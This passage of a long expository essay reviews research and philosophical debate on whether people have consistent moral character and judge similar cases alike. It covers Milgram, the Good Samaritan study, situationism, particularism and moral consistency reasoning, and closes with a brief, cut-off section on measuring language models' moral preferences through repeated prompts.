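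Outside the laboratory, people also have some choice about which temptations they meet. In an experiment by Caliari and Soraperra (2025), in *Dishonesty*, half of the participants sought out opportunities to cheat and used them, while another 40% did not seek them out and stayed honest when they faced one anyway. If people sort themselves like this in ordinary life, their conduct may look more consistent there than in an experiment that puts everybody in the same situations. It would also be hard to predict from past behaviour how somebody would act in a situation they have always avoided.

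### Behaviour in daily life

Meindl and colleagues (2015) studied college students' honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days using experience sampling, which prompts people for brief reports as they go about their day. As *Moral Character* reports, a student's behaviour at one moment correlated with the same student's behaviour later that day at between 0.35 and 0.74, depending on the trait and measure. Students' average behaviour in one half of the study correlated with their average in the other half at between 0.66 and 0.97.

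The aggregation formula predicts this jump from single reports to averages. If single reports correlate at 0.35, averages of ten will correlate at 0.84. But even the single reports were much more consistent than the behaviour of Hartshorne and May's pupils. One reason may be that people who think of themselves as honest rate themselves highly every time, whatever they have just done. Another is that students often spend the morning and afternoon with the same friends, facing the same few temptations.

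Recordings avoid relying on people's descriptions of themselves. In *Eavesdropping on character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues had 186 people wear a device that recorded short clips of sound over one or two weekends. Coders then noted moral behaviours such as showing sympathy or gratitude. Here too, the differences between people were stable, with correlations that *Moral Character* puts above 0.47. But the recordings capture what people say to those around them, so they don't show whether someone who reliably thanks friends would also return a lost wallet.

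The most serious forms of dishonesty may be too rare for either method to capture. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, point out that much everyday lying is trivial, like saying that one feels fine when one feels slightly worse than usual. Even a hundred such lies are little evidence of whether a person would commit fraud. Laboratory experiments have a different problem, because in most of them people act alone and cannot be caught, whereas everyday lies usually involve other people and may be discovered.

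Repeated self-reports can still predict a different kind of behaviour. In *Experience sampling, compassion, and eudaimonia*, people's reports of compassion and of living well in daily life predicted whether they would donate winnings from a task, but standard questionnaires did not. Many reports about particular moments may predict behaviour better than one general self-description because they average out chance variation and are closer to actual conduct.

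### From what people say to what they do

Even in a single imagined case, people's judgments of an act differ from their predictions of what they would do. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 240 students whether, in each of 15 dilemmas, it was acceptable to sacrifice someone for the greater good and whether they would do it. On average, the students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time but said they would make it 51% of the time, so some evidently said they would do what they judged unacceptable.

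The difference between what people said they would do and what they called acceptable depended on the victim. When the victim was a stranger, people said they would act in 58% of cases and called the act acceptable in 50%. When the victim was a close relative, such as a parent or child, they said they would act in 30% of cases and called it acceptable in 38%. Closeness to the victim therefore affects people's predictions of their own choices more than their moral judgments. Weights estimated from questions about what is acceptable would overstate people's willingness to sacrifice their relatives and understate their willingness to sacrifice strangers.

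People who say "I would do it" are only predicting their behaviour. Tassy and colleagues mention an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people facing a real decision inflicted more pain on someone than they had judged acceptable. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a version of the switch case. They showed participants five mice in one cage and one in another, and said the five would receive a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to direct it to the one. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the participants who faced this apparently real choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of another group, who only imagined the choice, said they would.

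Participants' answers to a set of traditional sacrificial dilemmas did not predict whether they would press the button. However, a test with only one decision has little power to detect a weak relationship, particularly when 84% of people decide the same way. The experiment also involved shocks to mice, while the dilemmas involve the deaths of people, and these differences may matter a great deal. The result is better evidence that dilemma scores predict this choice poorly than that people's values have no influence on their conduct.

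Answers to moral dilemmas may predict behaviour better when researchers separate the motives behind them. In a study that Shalvi and colleagues describe, people whose judgments showed more respect for moral rules cheated less on a coin-toss task, whether the money was for themselves or for a greater good. Concern for maximising welfare did not predict cheating in either case. Reigstad and colleagues had only a simple dilemma score for their Swedish, Austrian and American participants. Those who favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas gave very slightly less in the dictator game (a correlation of −0.08), and their contributions to the public good were no different.

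People's reports about their own likely misconduct are not much better at predicting whether they cheat. Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2016), in *What Deters Crime?*, asked 1,100 people in five countries how likely they were to commit seven minor offences, such as evading tax or bribing a police officer. The same people had just played a game in which they could earn more by lying about which side of a die they had picked in their heads. The two measures correlated at 0.08 overall. The correlation was 0.26 in the United States and 0.20 in Germany, mostly because of the students there, and was not reliable in China, Colombia or Portugal. Cheating in the game was limited, so luck probably accounted for much of the difference between players' scores.

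Behaviour in experiments sometimes predicts behaviour outside them. Gross and De Dreu list studies that connect lying about die rolls with fare-dodging, unexplained absence from work, misbehaviour at school and watering down milk for sale. But these successes do not show how often such predictions fail. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) more systematically compared people's choices in several economic games with their responses to real requests for help or money and their reports of past good deeds. Choices in the games explained both kinds of behaviour outside the laboratory poorly.

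Noise could explain part of this result, since one game and one request for help are probably unreliable measures of a person's generosity. If so, averaging over more games and requests would raise the correlation. If it stayed low, the behaviours themselves would have to be weakly related.

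## Does the evidence show that people lack moral character?

Psychologists had argued for decades about the low correlations between one honest act and another before many philosophers took notice. In the late 1990s, Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the situationist research to argue against virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. Doris wrote in *Lack of Character* (2002), "People typically lack character".

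Their target was the global trait, a disposition such as honesty that should show itself in all kinds of relevant situations. Someone with the global trait of temperance eats moderately at a restaurant tonight and again next month, and also drinks moderately, both at parties and alone. A local trait covers only a narrow kind of situation, such as eating at restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the core of the argument roughly like this:

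1. If most people had virtues or vices that were global traits, careful experiments would show most people behaving accordingly across many situations.
2. Careful experiments do not show this.
3. Therefore, most people do not have such virtues or vices.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It allows for a few people who are truly virtuous or vicious, and for local traits, which Doris accepts. He thinks a person might reliably help a stranger after a small stroke of luck and reliably walk past without one. But a trait that narrow predicts only what the person will do when the same situation recurs. To predict their behavior in other situations, we would have to know which of those the trait covers.

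### The dime, the seminary and the shock machine

The most startling results come from an experiment by Isen and Levin (1972), who left a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers but not for others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers. According to *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998), 14 of the 16 callers who found a dime helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't find one. Hardly anyone would regard a spare dime as a reason to help a stranger, so whether people helped seems to have depended on something morally irrelevant.

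This experiment has also had replication problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though many other studies have linked good moods with helping. In Isen and Levin's follow-up, people who had found a dime could post an apparently lost letter. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the follow-up, in which finding a dime made no difference. Good moods may well make people more helpful, but the first experiment's gap of 84 percentage points, in a sample of 41, is not a reliable estimate of how much.

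Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to record a short talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. Five of the 8 students who had time to spare (63%) offered some kind of help, as did 10 of the 22 who had to go straight over (45%) and 1 of the 10 who believed they were late (10%).

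Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after a priest has passed him by. These students helped more often than those speaking on a different topic (53% compared with 29%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 20 students per topic, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 50 percentage points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that thinking about the parable makes no difference, although it is famous for suggesting this.

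Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help. But in a sample of 40, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a correlation of 0.20, the size of the one between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. Hurry correlated with helping at −0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. That is only a little stronger than the 0.30 that Mischel gave as the usual limit for personality questionnaires. An effect can look much larger when it is reported as a difference in percentages than as a correlation.

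Personality seemed to matter more for how people helped than for whether they stopped. Among the 16 helpers, those with more orthodox religious beliefs were more likely to insist on staying, or on taking the man somewhere, after he had said he was fine (a correlation of 0.63). Darley and Batson suggest that stopping is a split-second decision, while personality can have more influence on the kind of help someone gives.

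The third experiment is the best known. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, with the voltage rising each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version that philosophers usually cite, 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts, despite screams and pleas to stop. People who only imagined the experiment had predicted that at most 1% or 2% would go that far.

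Milgram ran many other versions, which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, reanalysed together. Across the 21 versions they could compare, 43.6% of the 740 participants went to the maximum, but the rate varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
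| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Of the 14 features that Haslam and colleagues coded, eight reliably affected obedience, including the experimenter's orders and the participant's closeness to the learner. Moving the experiment from Yale University to a shabby office did not reliably affect obedience, although textbooks often contrast the two settings.

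Experiments since the 1960s have also found high obedience. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, a later experiment modelled on Milgram's, nearly all the participants obeyed, even when they expected to take the learner's place afterwards. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* mentions that only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused orders to give somebody real shocks. Psychologists still disagree about why people obey. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists explanations including a social norm against openly defying authority, surprise at an unexpected role, and a tendency to continue what one has started.

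### What can we learn from seeing each person once?

None of the three classic experiments compared the same person's behaviour in different situations. Nobody knows whether the seminarians who stopped when they had time would also have been the most likely to stop when late. Hurry could make everyone less helpful without changing who is more helpful than whom, just as the imaginary Ana and Ben kept their order in the footbridge case. The experiments therefore show that situations change average behaviour. The case against people behaving consistently across situations has to rest on studies that follow the same people, such as Hartshorne and May's.

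The experiments do bear on a more demanding idea of character, in which a compassionate person helps whenever help is called for. Chance decided who found a dime, so the callers who found none should resemble the rest. If compassion requires helping to pick up the papers, the best estimate is that 4% of callers were compassionate, and the share was probably no more than about 20%, allowing for the small sample.

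Many defenders of Aristotle are content with that result. They reply that virtue ethics describes what people should become, and that Aristotle thought most people avoid wrongdoing only from fear of punishment. Doris grants that the experiments cannot rule out that a few people are exemplary. But he answers that much of the appeal of virtue ethics comes from its promise of a realistic moral education, and that this promise is harder to sustain if almost nobody can complete the education.

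### Consistent by whose description?

Other philosophers deny that the behaviour was inconsistent. Rachana Kamtekar argues that a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation in judgment and feeling as well as action. Behaviour that looks erratic to an observer may make sense given the person's own values and plans. Gopal Sreenivasan, among others, doubts that we can learn much about compassion from the seminary and Milgram experiments.

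The seminary experiment fits this reply well. The students were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson themselves suggest that conflict, rather than callousness, could explain why they didn't stop. A student who gives weight both to helping strangers and to keeping appointments may stop when early and walk on when late without any change in values. Those choices would be coherent under the weighted-sum model.

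Doris replies that an account of virtue concerned only with how people see the world would have to admire someone whose perceptions were excellent but whose conduct was average. He adds that perception also varies with the situation. In interviews afterwards, some of the hurried students said they had realised only in hindsight that the scene called for a moral decision.

Kamtekar's reply also risks explaining too much, because an inventive observer can find an outlook that makes almost any series of acts consistent. To test it, researchers would have to ask people in advance what matters to them and which situations they regard as alike, then use the answers to predict their behaviour. The reply is weakest at explaining the dime experiment, since finding a dime is hardly a reason to help on anybody's outlook, but that experiment's result is also the least secure.

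Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, distinguishes lacking a trait from being temporarily unable to show it. Stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can make it harder for a person to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Someone who freezes in Milgram's laboratory may still be compassionate, just as a fluent French speaker whose mind goes blank in an oral examination still knows French.

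Evidence about bystanders gives this some support. In Latané and Rodin's (1969) experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. When they were alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% did so when a stranger beside them didn't react. The stranger's calm made it less clear that anything was wrong. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 219 street-camera recordings of public aggression, where the trouble was presumably plainer. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of cases. But on average fewer than 4 of the 16 people present did so, and a person in a crowd has different reasons from a person sitting next to one stranger.

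Piovarchy's distinction is less convincing for traits such as courage, which people value because it holds up under stress. Aristotle thought that virtue shows most in difficult circumstances. Still, the proposal is testable. If unfamiliarity prevents compassionate people from helping, they should help more often than others once the situation is familiar. If they don't, there is little reason to believe they had a hidden trait.

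### Egoists, cowards and mixed characters

Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, finds a gap in the situationists' reasoning. Situationists ask whether people behave consistently well or consistently badly, and when people do neither, they infer that the situation controls behavior. Kleingeld imagines a politician who helps people in need when cameras are present and ignores them otherwise. The politician acts from self-interest every time, because cameras affect the chances of election, but a situationist might see a local trait of beneficence in front of cameras. Egoism can therefore be a global trait even though it produces a mixture of good and bad acts.

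The same holds for cowardice and moral laziness. A coward may help when it is safe and obey Milgram's experimenter for fear of a rebuke. A coward should also find it easier to disobey when the experimenter has left the room, as many of Milgram's participants did.

Kleingeld claims only that the experiments do not rule out the possibility that most people are egoists or cowards. Researchers would have to follow the same people through many situations to find out, and she notes that such studies hardly exist. The economic games give a partial test, because a consistent egoist should keep all the money whenever the partner is an anonymous stranger. Yet the Norwegians who had given nothing in Reigstad and colleagues' first two games cooperated some of the time four months later. Some may have misunderstood the rules or answered carelessly, but their behavior fits strict egoism poorly, even though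 this is the group where one would most expect to find it.

Kleingeld also objects to the practical advice that situationists draw from the research. Doris imagines a married person whose flirtatious colleague proposes dinner while the spouse is away. He says the person should decline the invitation rather than rely on character to resist temptation at dinner. Kleingeld replies that somebody who reliably spots and avoids temptations because they value fidelity already acts on a moral commitment across many situations, which situationists call unrealistic. Situationists might answer that people do this planning in calm moments, which are themselves a narrow kind of situation. They would then have to explain why the commitment guides people's planning so much better than it guides their behavior at the dinner.

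The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have mixed traits, which are global but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A mixed trait is a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. For example, someone may be disposed to relieve suffering when they feel empathy and to avoid embarrassment when others are watching. As a result, they may help a friend generously but hesitate to knock on a stranger's door after hearing a scream.

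Unlike a list of local traits, this account can make predictions about new situations. If fear of embarrassment held someone back in the experiment with the crash next door, the same fear should make it hard for that person to defy an experimenter or interrupt a racist joke. Whether it does is an open empirical question for each component. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* objects to Miller's view that a trait is nothing more than its component beliefs and desires, and argues that the trait explains the components. For prediction, the more pressing problem is identifying the components before seeing how the person behaves.

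### Stable patterns of change

Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had taken his book to deny that people are consistent at all. With Yuichi Shoda, he later developed a theory in which a person's beliefs, desires, goals and plans remain fairly stable, but different features of situations activate different ones. Each person therefore has a characteristic set of if-then patterns, such as "if a peer teases her, she shouts; if an adult warns her, she goes quiet".

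Mischel, Shoda and Jack Wright recorded how aggressively each child at a summer treatment camp behaved in recurring situations, including teasing by a peer, an approach from a peer and a warning from an adult. Children differed in which situations provoked them. One child might become verbally aggressive when teased, while another rarely would. Mischel and Shoda concluded that a person's pattern of behavior across situations is itself a stable part of personality.

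An average can hide stable differences in how children respond to particular situations. In a hypothetical example, Eva is aggressive on 60% of the occasions when a peer teases her and 10% of those when an adult warns her, while Finn's rates are reversed. If teasing and warnings are equally common, each child is aggressive 35% of the time, so they would have the same general aggression score. In a group containing both kinds of children, aggression when teased would correlate negatively with aggression when warned, even though each child behaved consistently within each situation.

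Suppose that a football coach mocks both children for missing a shot. The coach is an adult, but mockery resembles teasing. Eva will probably shout at the coach if her aggression is a reaction to humiliation, but probably not if it is a reaction to challenges from her equals. Her record at the camp fits both explanations, so we can't use it to predict which she will do.

Mischel distinguishes the features an outside observer would list, such as the place and the activity, from those that matter psychologically to the person. Someone who feels criticised at a bowling alley and at the office may react defensively in both. This resembles the distinction between surface and abstract features, except that the relevant abstract features may differ from person to person. Therefore, until further cases show which feature triggers the behaviour, an if-then pattern mostly redescribes what the person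 has already done and can't predict what they will do in a new kind of situation.

In 1999 the psychologist John Johnson complained more broadly that the theory only renames the desires and beliefs people have always used to explain each other's behaviour. The theory also doesn't settle the argument with Doris. Some triggers may operate in a wide range of situations and others in very few, so the theory is compatible with both global and local traits.

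### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme's Whole Trait Theory starts from how much each person varies. Over two weeks, someone may be very generous at one moment and only moderately so at another. They treat a trait as the whole distribution of these momentary states, together with the goals, interpretations and other processes that produce them. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* gives the example of Emma, whose generosity ranges from medium to very high, and Ingrid, whose generosity centres on a lower level. The two women may sometimes behave alike even though their distributions differ.

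Suppose Emma's generosity averages 5 and Ingrid's 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and each varies around her average with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the distributions are bell-shaped and we observe each woman at a random moment, Ingrid will be more generous than Emma about one time in five. Over many moments, Emma will almost certainly have the higher average.

The distribution predicts the next two weeks well if they contain a similar mix of situations. It is much less useful for predicting behavior in a new kind of situation, such as Milgram's laboratory, which could lower both women's compassion by an unknown amount. At best, we could predict that Emma would still be more compassionate than Ingrid, but that assumes the disputed consistency across situations.

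We could predict behavior better from the processes behind the distribution. McCabe and Fleeson (2012) found that people's goals at a given moment predicted 50–75% of the variation in their personality states, far more than correlations between single moral acts would suggest. However, these were states such as being outgoing, which may not work like honesty or compassion. To use the result in a new situation, we would also need to know which goal the person will adopt there. For example, someone who wants both to be kind and to please authority might pursue either goal in Milgram's shock experiment.

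### What remains in dispute

Few psychologists still think that stable differences between people are an illusion. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, treat it as established that people differ in their moral values and behaviour, and that these differences help predict how they fare at work and elsewhere in life. Philosophers who agree about the correlations can still disagree about whether they count as moral character.

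Part of the disagreement is about how much calling someone "honest" implies about what they will do. Doris expects a trait to raise the probability of a particular act markedly above chance. A correlation as low as Hartshorne and May's may be too weak for an employer choosing one cashier to rely on, but it could be very useful to a bank with 10,000 employees.

Sun and Schwitzgebel distinguish between a trait score that reflects an underlying disposition, which causes many kinds of moral behaviour, and one that merely sums those behaviours. Socioeconomic status is usually a sum, since it combines income, education and wealth, which can change independently. If moral goodness is similar, an honest but cold person and a kind but deceitful person could have the same score, and it would be a poor guide to what either will do next. A common cause would justify predictions about new situations,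 but weak positive correlations cannot prove that one exists, because several narrower, partly overlapping habits would also produce them.

Even with a perfect record of someone's behaviour, researchers would have to decide which acts count as good and how much weight to give honesty relative to kindness. Sun and Schwitzgebel think these problems are less severe for single traits such as compassion than for overall goodness, but they remain. For example, how good it is to donate a $100 windfall may depend on whether the donor's children need dental work. A person who donates one windfall and spends the next year's on a child's teeth would look inconsistent on a scale that counts only donations, but might be acting on the same values both times.

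## When is it a mistake to judge similar cases differently?

A donor who gives away one year's windfall but spends the next year's on a child's dental care can give a reason that most people would accept. Somebody who helps a stranger only after finding a dime in a phone booth would struggle to explain why the dime should matter. Both people treat similar situations differently, so that alone cannot make the second person's behaviour a mistake.

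The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges an act wrong must also judge wrong any act like it in all relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces the idea to Kant. So a person who judges two cases differently is committed to there being some relevant difference between them, and even philosophers who reject moral principles accept this.

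But universalizability does not settle which differences are relevant, and any two real situations differ somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who tells friends the truth and lies to strangers. This is inconsistent if the person's rule is "don't lie", but not if it is "don't lie to your friends". The second rule may be unfair to strangers, but a person who follows it is still consistent. A universal rule cannot name individuals, but people who want an exception for themselves can usually describe a rule that exempts them without naming them.

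Philosophers also disagree about how well a person must be able to defend judging two similar cases differently. The weakest test requires only that a relevant difference exist, even if the person doesn't know what it is, and hardly anyone could be shown to fail it. A stricter test requires the person to name the difference. The strictest requires them to state a principle that covers all similar cases, and many people who would throw the switch but not push the man in the trolley problem would fail it.

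### Can a reason change sides?

Hare's critic Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Dancy took Hare to assume that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case must do so in every case, though other philosophers dispute this reading. Dancy's own view, holism about reasons, is that the same feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third.

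His first examples are not about morality. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the promise was made under force.

Generalists, who think that moral thought does depend on principles, can reply that the example leaves out part of the reason. On their view, the full reason is that one promised freely, and this always counts in favour of keeping the promise. If someone objects that a person might freely promise to do something immoral, the generalist adds that the promised act must not be immoral, and keeps adding conditions until nobody can think of another exception.

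Dancy answers that the promise counts in favour of the act, while the additions, such as the absence of force, only enable it to do so. Any case that fits the long description is therefore guaranteed to contain a reason, but Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. Another difficulty is that very detailed reasons may seldom recur, and a reason that occurs only once does not help predict the next choice.

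A second generalist reply is that only superficial reasons vary. A son's expectation that his father will visit today is sometimes a reason for the father to travel to London and sometimes not, depending on whether he promised to come. The expectation matters because of the promise, which always counts. On this view, if a feature's moral weight seems to change between cases, that suggests the researcher has picked a surface feature and should look for the abstract feature behind it. Dancy doubts that even the most plausible abstract features, such as considerateness, always count. He says it would be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow, but that is hardly a reason to do it.

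For predicting choices, whether anyone could list the exceptions matters more than which facts count as "reasons". Holism allows for such a list. On one interpretation, Kant thought that an act's contribution to someone's happiness counts in its favour if the act is otherwise consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing if it isn't. The weight of happiness then varies by a rule that a researcher could learn. If no finite list of exceptions is possible, past cases can only suggest what to look for. Dancy accepts that a feature that mattered in one case might well matter in the next, but he thinks we have to look at the next case to find out.

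### Killing and letting die in two settings

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a famous pair from James Rachels, in which two men each plan to drown a young cousin in the bathtub. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Most people struggle to see a moral difference, and Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

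The same change makes a large difference in a trolley case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Suppose there are five people on each track. A bystander who turns the trolley kills five, while one who leaves it alone lets the other five die. Five people die either way, but it seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley.

If the wrongness of an act were a sum that included a fixed penalty for killing, the bathtub cases would imply that the penalty is zero, while the trolley case would imply that it is more than zero. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised arguments like Rachels's for relying on such a sum and so assuming that if a feature matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. Kagan saw no reason to add the effects of different features rather than, for example, multiply them.

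Kamm defends a principle of contextual interaction, which holds that the same feature can have different moral effects in different settings. This does not make her a particularist. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, quotes her advice to collect as many judgments about cases as necessary, and not to dismiss a judgment as an error because it conflicts with a simple principle. She recommends assuming instead that some other principle accounts for all the judgments.

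In Warren Quinn's explanation of the bathtub cases, killing matters in the same way there as it does at the switch. He argues that people have a stronger right against being killed than against being left to die, so killing needs a stronger justification. Smith and Jones have no justification, so their acts can be equally bad even though one violates a stronger right. At the switch, saving five people is not enough to justify killing five others. The apparent interaction may therefore come from comparing answers to different questions, since people judge how bad an unjustified act is in the bathtub cases and whether an act is justified at the switch.

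The bathtub judgments are also open to dispute. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith did not have the option of letting him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones. Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would somehow bring the boy back to life, we could kill Smith but not Jones.

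Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends a form of addition, using the Kantian view that happiness is good for the virtuous to have but bad for the vicious to have. Some invented numbers show the problem that this view poses:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Difference that happiness makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Vicious person | −6 | −2 | −4 |

Here, happiness has no fixed value that we could add to the value of virtue or vice. But Brown argues that this refutes only a naive kind of addition, which counts overlapping parts of a situation twice. If combinations can also have value, such as the fact that a person is happy if virtuous, we can find values that add up to almost any evaluation of the four situations.

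Addition then rules out very little, so it is easy to defend but much less useful for prediction. As with the interactions in the traffic dilemmas, we can't assign a value to a combination until we see how people judge it.

### Which judgment should give way?

When people notice that their verdicts on similar cases conflict, they can look for a relevant difference between the cases or change their minds. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this process moral consistency reasoning. They illustrate it with the story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother decided they had to surrender him, because the Nazis would murder the whole family if the rescue were discovered. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. She could not accept that the other family should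 give Marius up, saw no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and agreed to help Jan.

The mother's original verdicts were about different people, so they did not logically contradict each other. Campbell and Kumar call two such verdicts practically inconsistent when they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same.

Paulo sets out the process in five steps, using an argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people think that they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but that they don't have to give up luxuries to feed a starving child abroad.

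1. Each case prompts a quick intuitive response.
2. Slower reasoning notices that the cases are similar and suggests a difference, such as distance.
3. If distance does not seem to matter, the person feels uncomfortable about the conflict and wants to resolve it.
4. The person either revises the less tenable response or suggests another difference.
5. A new case tests that difference, and the process starts again.

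For example, someone might say that many other people could help the starving child. Singer responds by imagining other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If a passerby still has a duty to save the drowning child, the presence of other possible helpers does not explain a difference in duty between the two cases.

This process can reveal a conflict without showing which verdict is wrong. Marius's mother could have replied that the family in Oslo would have to surrender him too, and a reader of Singer could decide that saving the drowning child is optional. Other dilemmas contain no inconsistency. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Paulo points out that the student could consistently regard both as good causes and still not know what to do.

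People may also reason this way less often than Campbell and Kumar suggest. Their evidence comes from experiments in which people were more likely to rate the switch and the push alike if they judged the push first. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) replies that these order effects have several other plausible explanations and are small, about half a point on a seven-point scale in one of the experiments. It also finds no research on how often people reason this way in everyday life, or on whether the resulting changes of mind last.

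Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, adds general principles to the comparison. Norman Daniels, whom Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong quote, defines it as working back and forth between our judgments about cases, our principles and the theoretical considerations behind them, revising any of these until they fit together acceptably.

Suppose someone believes that we should always do whatever saves the most lives, but condemns a surgeon who kills one patient to save five. They could restrict the principle, as many participants in Horne and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. A committed utilitarian might instead keep the principle and accept that the surgeon may kill the patient. Paulo cites philosophers who observe that people nearly always keep their judgment about the case and revise the principle. But the method does not require this, so two people who start with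 the same conflict can end up with opposite but coherent views.

### Three kinds of failure

Three main explanations are possible when someone judges two structurally similar cases differently. Their judgment may have changed at random, a feature they would disown may have influenced them, or they may endorse the difference on reflection. Different evidence supports each explanation.

| | Judging the same case again | Varying only the suspected feature | Asking whether the feature should matter |
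|---|---|---|---|
| Random change | The verdict often changes | No regular effect | There is no particular feature to ask about |
| Disowned influence | The verdict is usually the same if the influence is the same | Regular effect | The person says no |
| Endorsed difference | The verdict is usually the same | Regular effect | The person says yes and applies it to new cases |

To identify random change, researchers need to know how often people change their verdict on the same case. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, people did so 14% of the time after a week. If 16% of people gave opposite verdicts on two similar cases a week apart, random change could account for nearly all of the disagreement. If 40% did, most of the disagreement would need another explanation.

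Random changes should also have no consistent direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that when people changed a rating but stayed on the same side of the scale, 45% of the changes made the rating more extreme, so people were not generally becoming more confident. They add that some changes may be measurement error, perhaps because people take invented dilemmas less seriously than real ones.

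People are poor at noticing what affects their judgments, so researchers must vary a feature at random to show that it influences them. The order of the cases is the clearest example of an influence that most people would say should not matter. A difference between two groups shows only that the feature affected some of their members. To show that it affected a particular person, researchers must vary it repeatedly for that person. They should also ask participants whether the feature ought to matter before revealing that it did, since people may otherwise defend it to justify their answers.

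Someone who thinks a difference between cases matters should apply it even when it works against them. If a man says distance excuses him from feeding a starving child abroad, we can ask whether it would also excuse wealthy foreigners from feeding his own child. If he says no, he is probably making an exception for himself. Dancy thinks the remedy for such special pleading is to look harder at the case rather than adopt a principle, but reversing the roles at least lets other people check for it.

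Whether researchers classify a change in someone's judgments as random or as the effect of an influence the person would disown depends partly on what they measure. If a person judges more harshly when tired, the changes will look random to anyone who has no record of how the person slept. If the person learned that tiredness was the cause, they might well disown its influence.

It can be hard to tell whether people endorse or disown a difference in their judgments, because their endorsement can change too. Marius's mother was ready to surrender Jan until her son's question led her to compare the two young men. A different question might have led her to focus on her duty to protect her family. So researchers need to check whether people still endorse a difference on another day and after hearing the case against it.

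Some people may also respond to a real difference that they cannot name, as particularists would expect. If their verdicts follow a regular pattern across new cases, that is evidence that they are not just guessing.

Finally, a person can endorse a difference on reflection and still be wrong about its importance. Someone who thinks that the deaths of foreigners matter less might say so every week, apply the view to every new case and accept that foreigners may think the same about deaths in their country. Their different verdicts would accurately reflect their values, so a critic would have to argue against those values to show that they were mistaken.

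## Do language models judge similar dilemmas alike?

Researchers can give a language model the same dilemma sixty times in separate conversations, measure the random variation in its answers directly, and then see how changing a single phrase affects them. This is harder with people, who remember their earlier answers and soon tire of the questions.

### Measuring a model's preference

A single reply is a poor guide to a model's preference because the wording of the question and the order of the options can both affect the answer. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) therefore presented each dilemma to a model in three question forms, with the options in both orders, and repeated each combination ten times. They measured the model's preference for breaking a moral rule as the share of the 60 replies in which it chose to do so, so 42 such replies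 would give a preference of 0.70.

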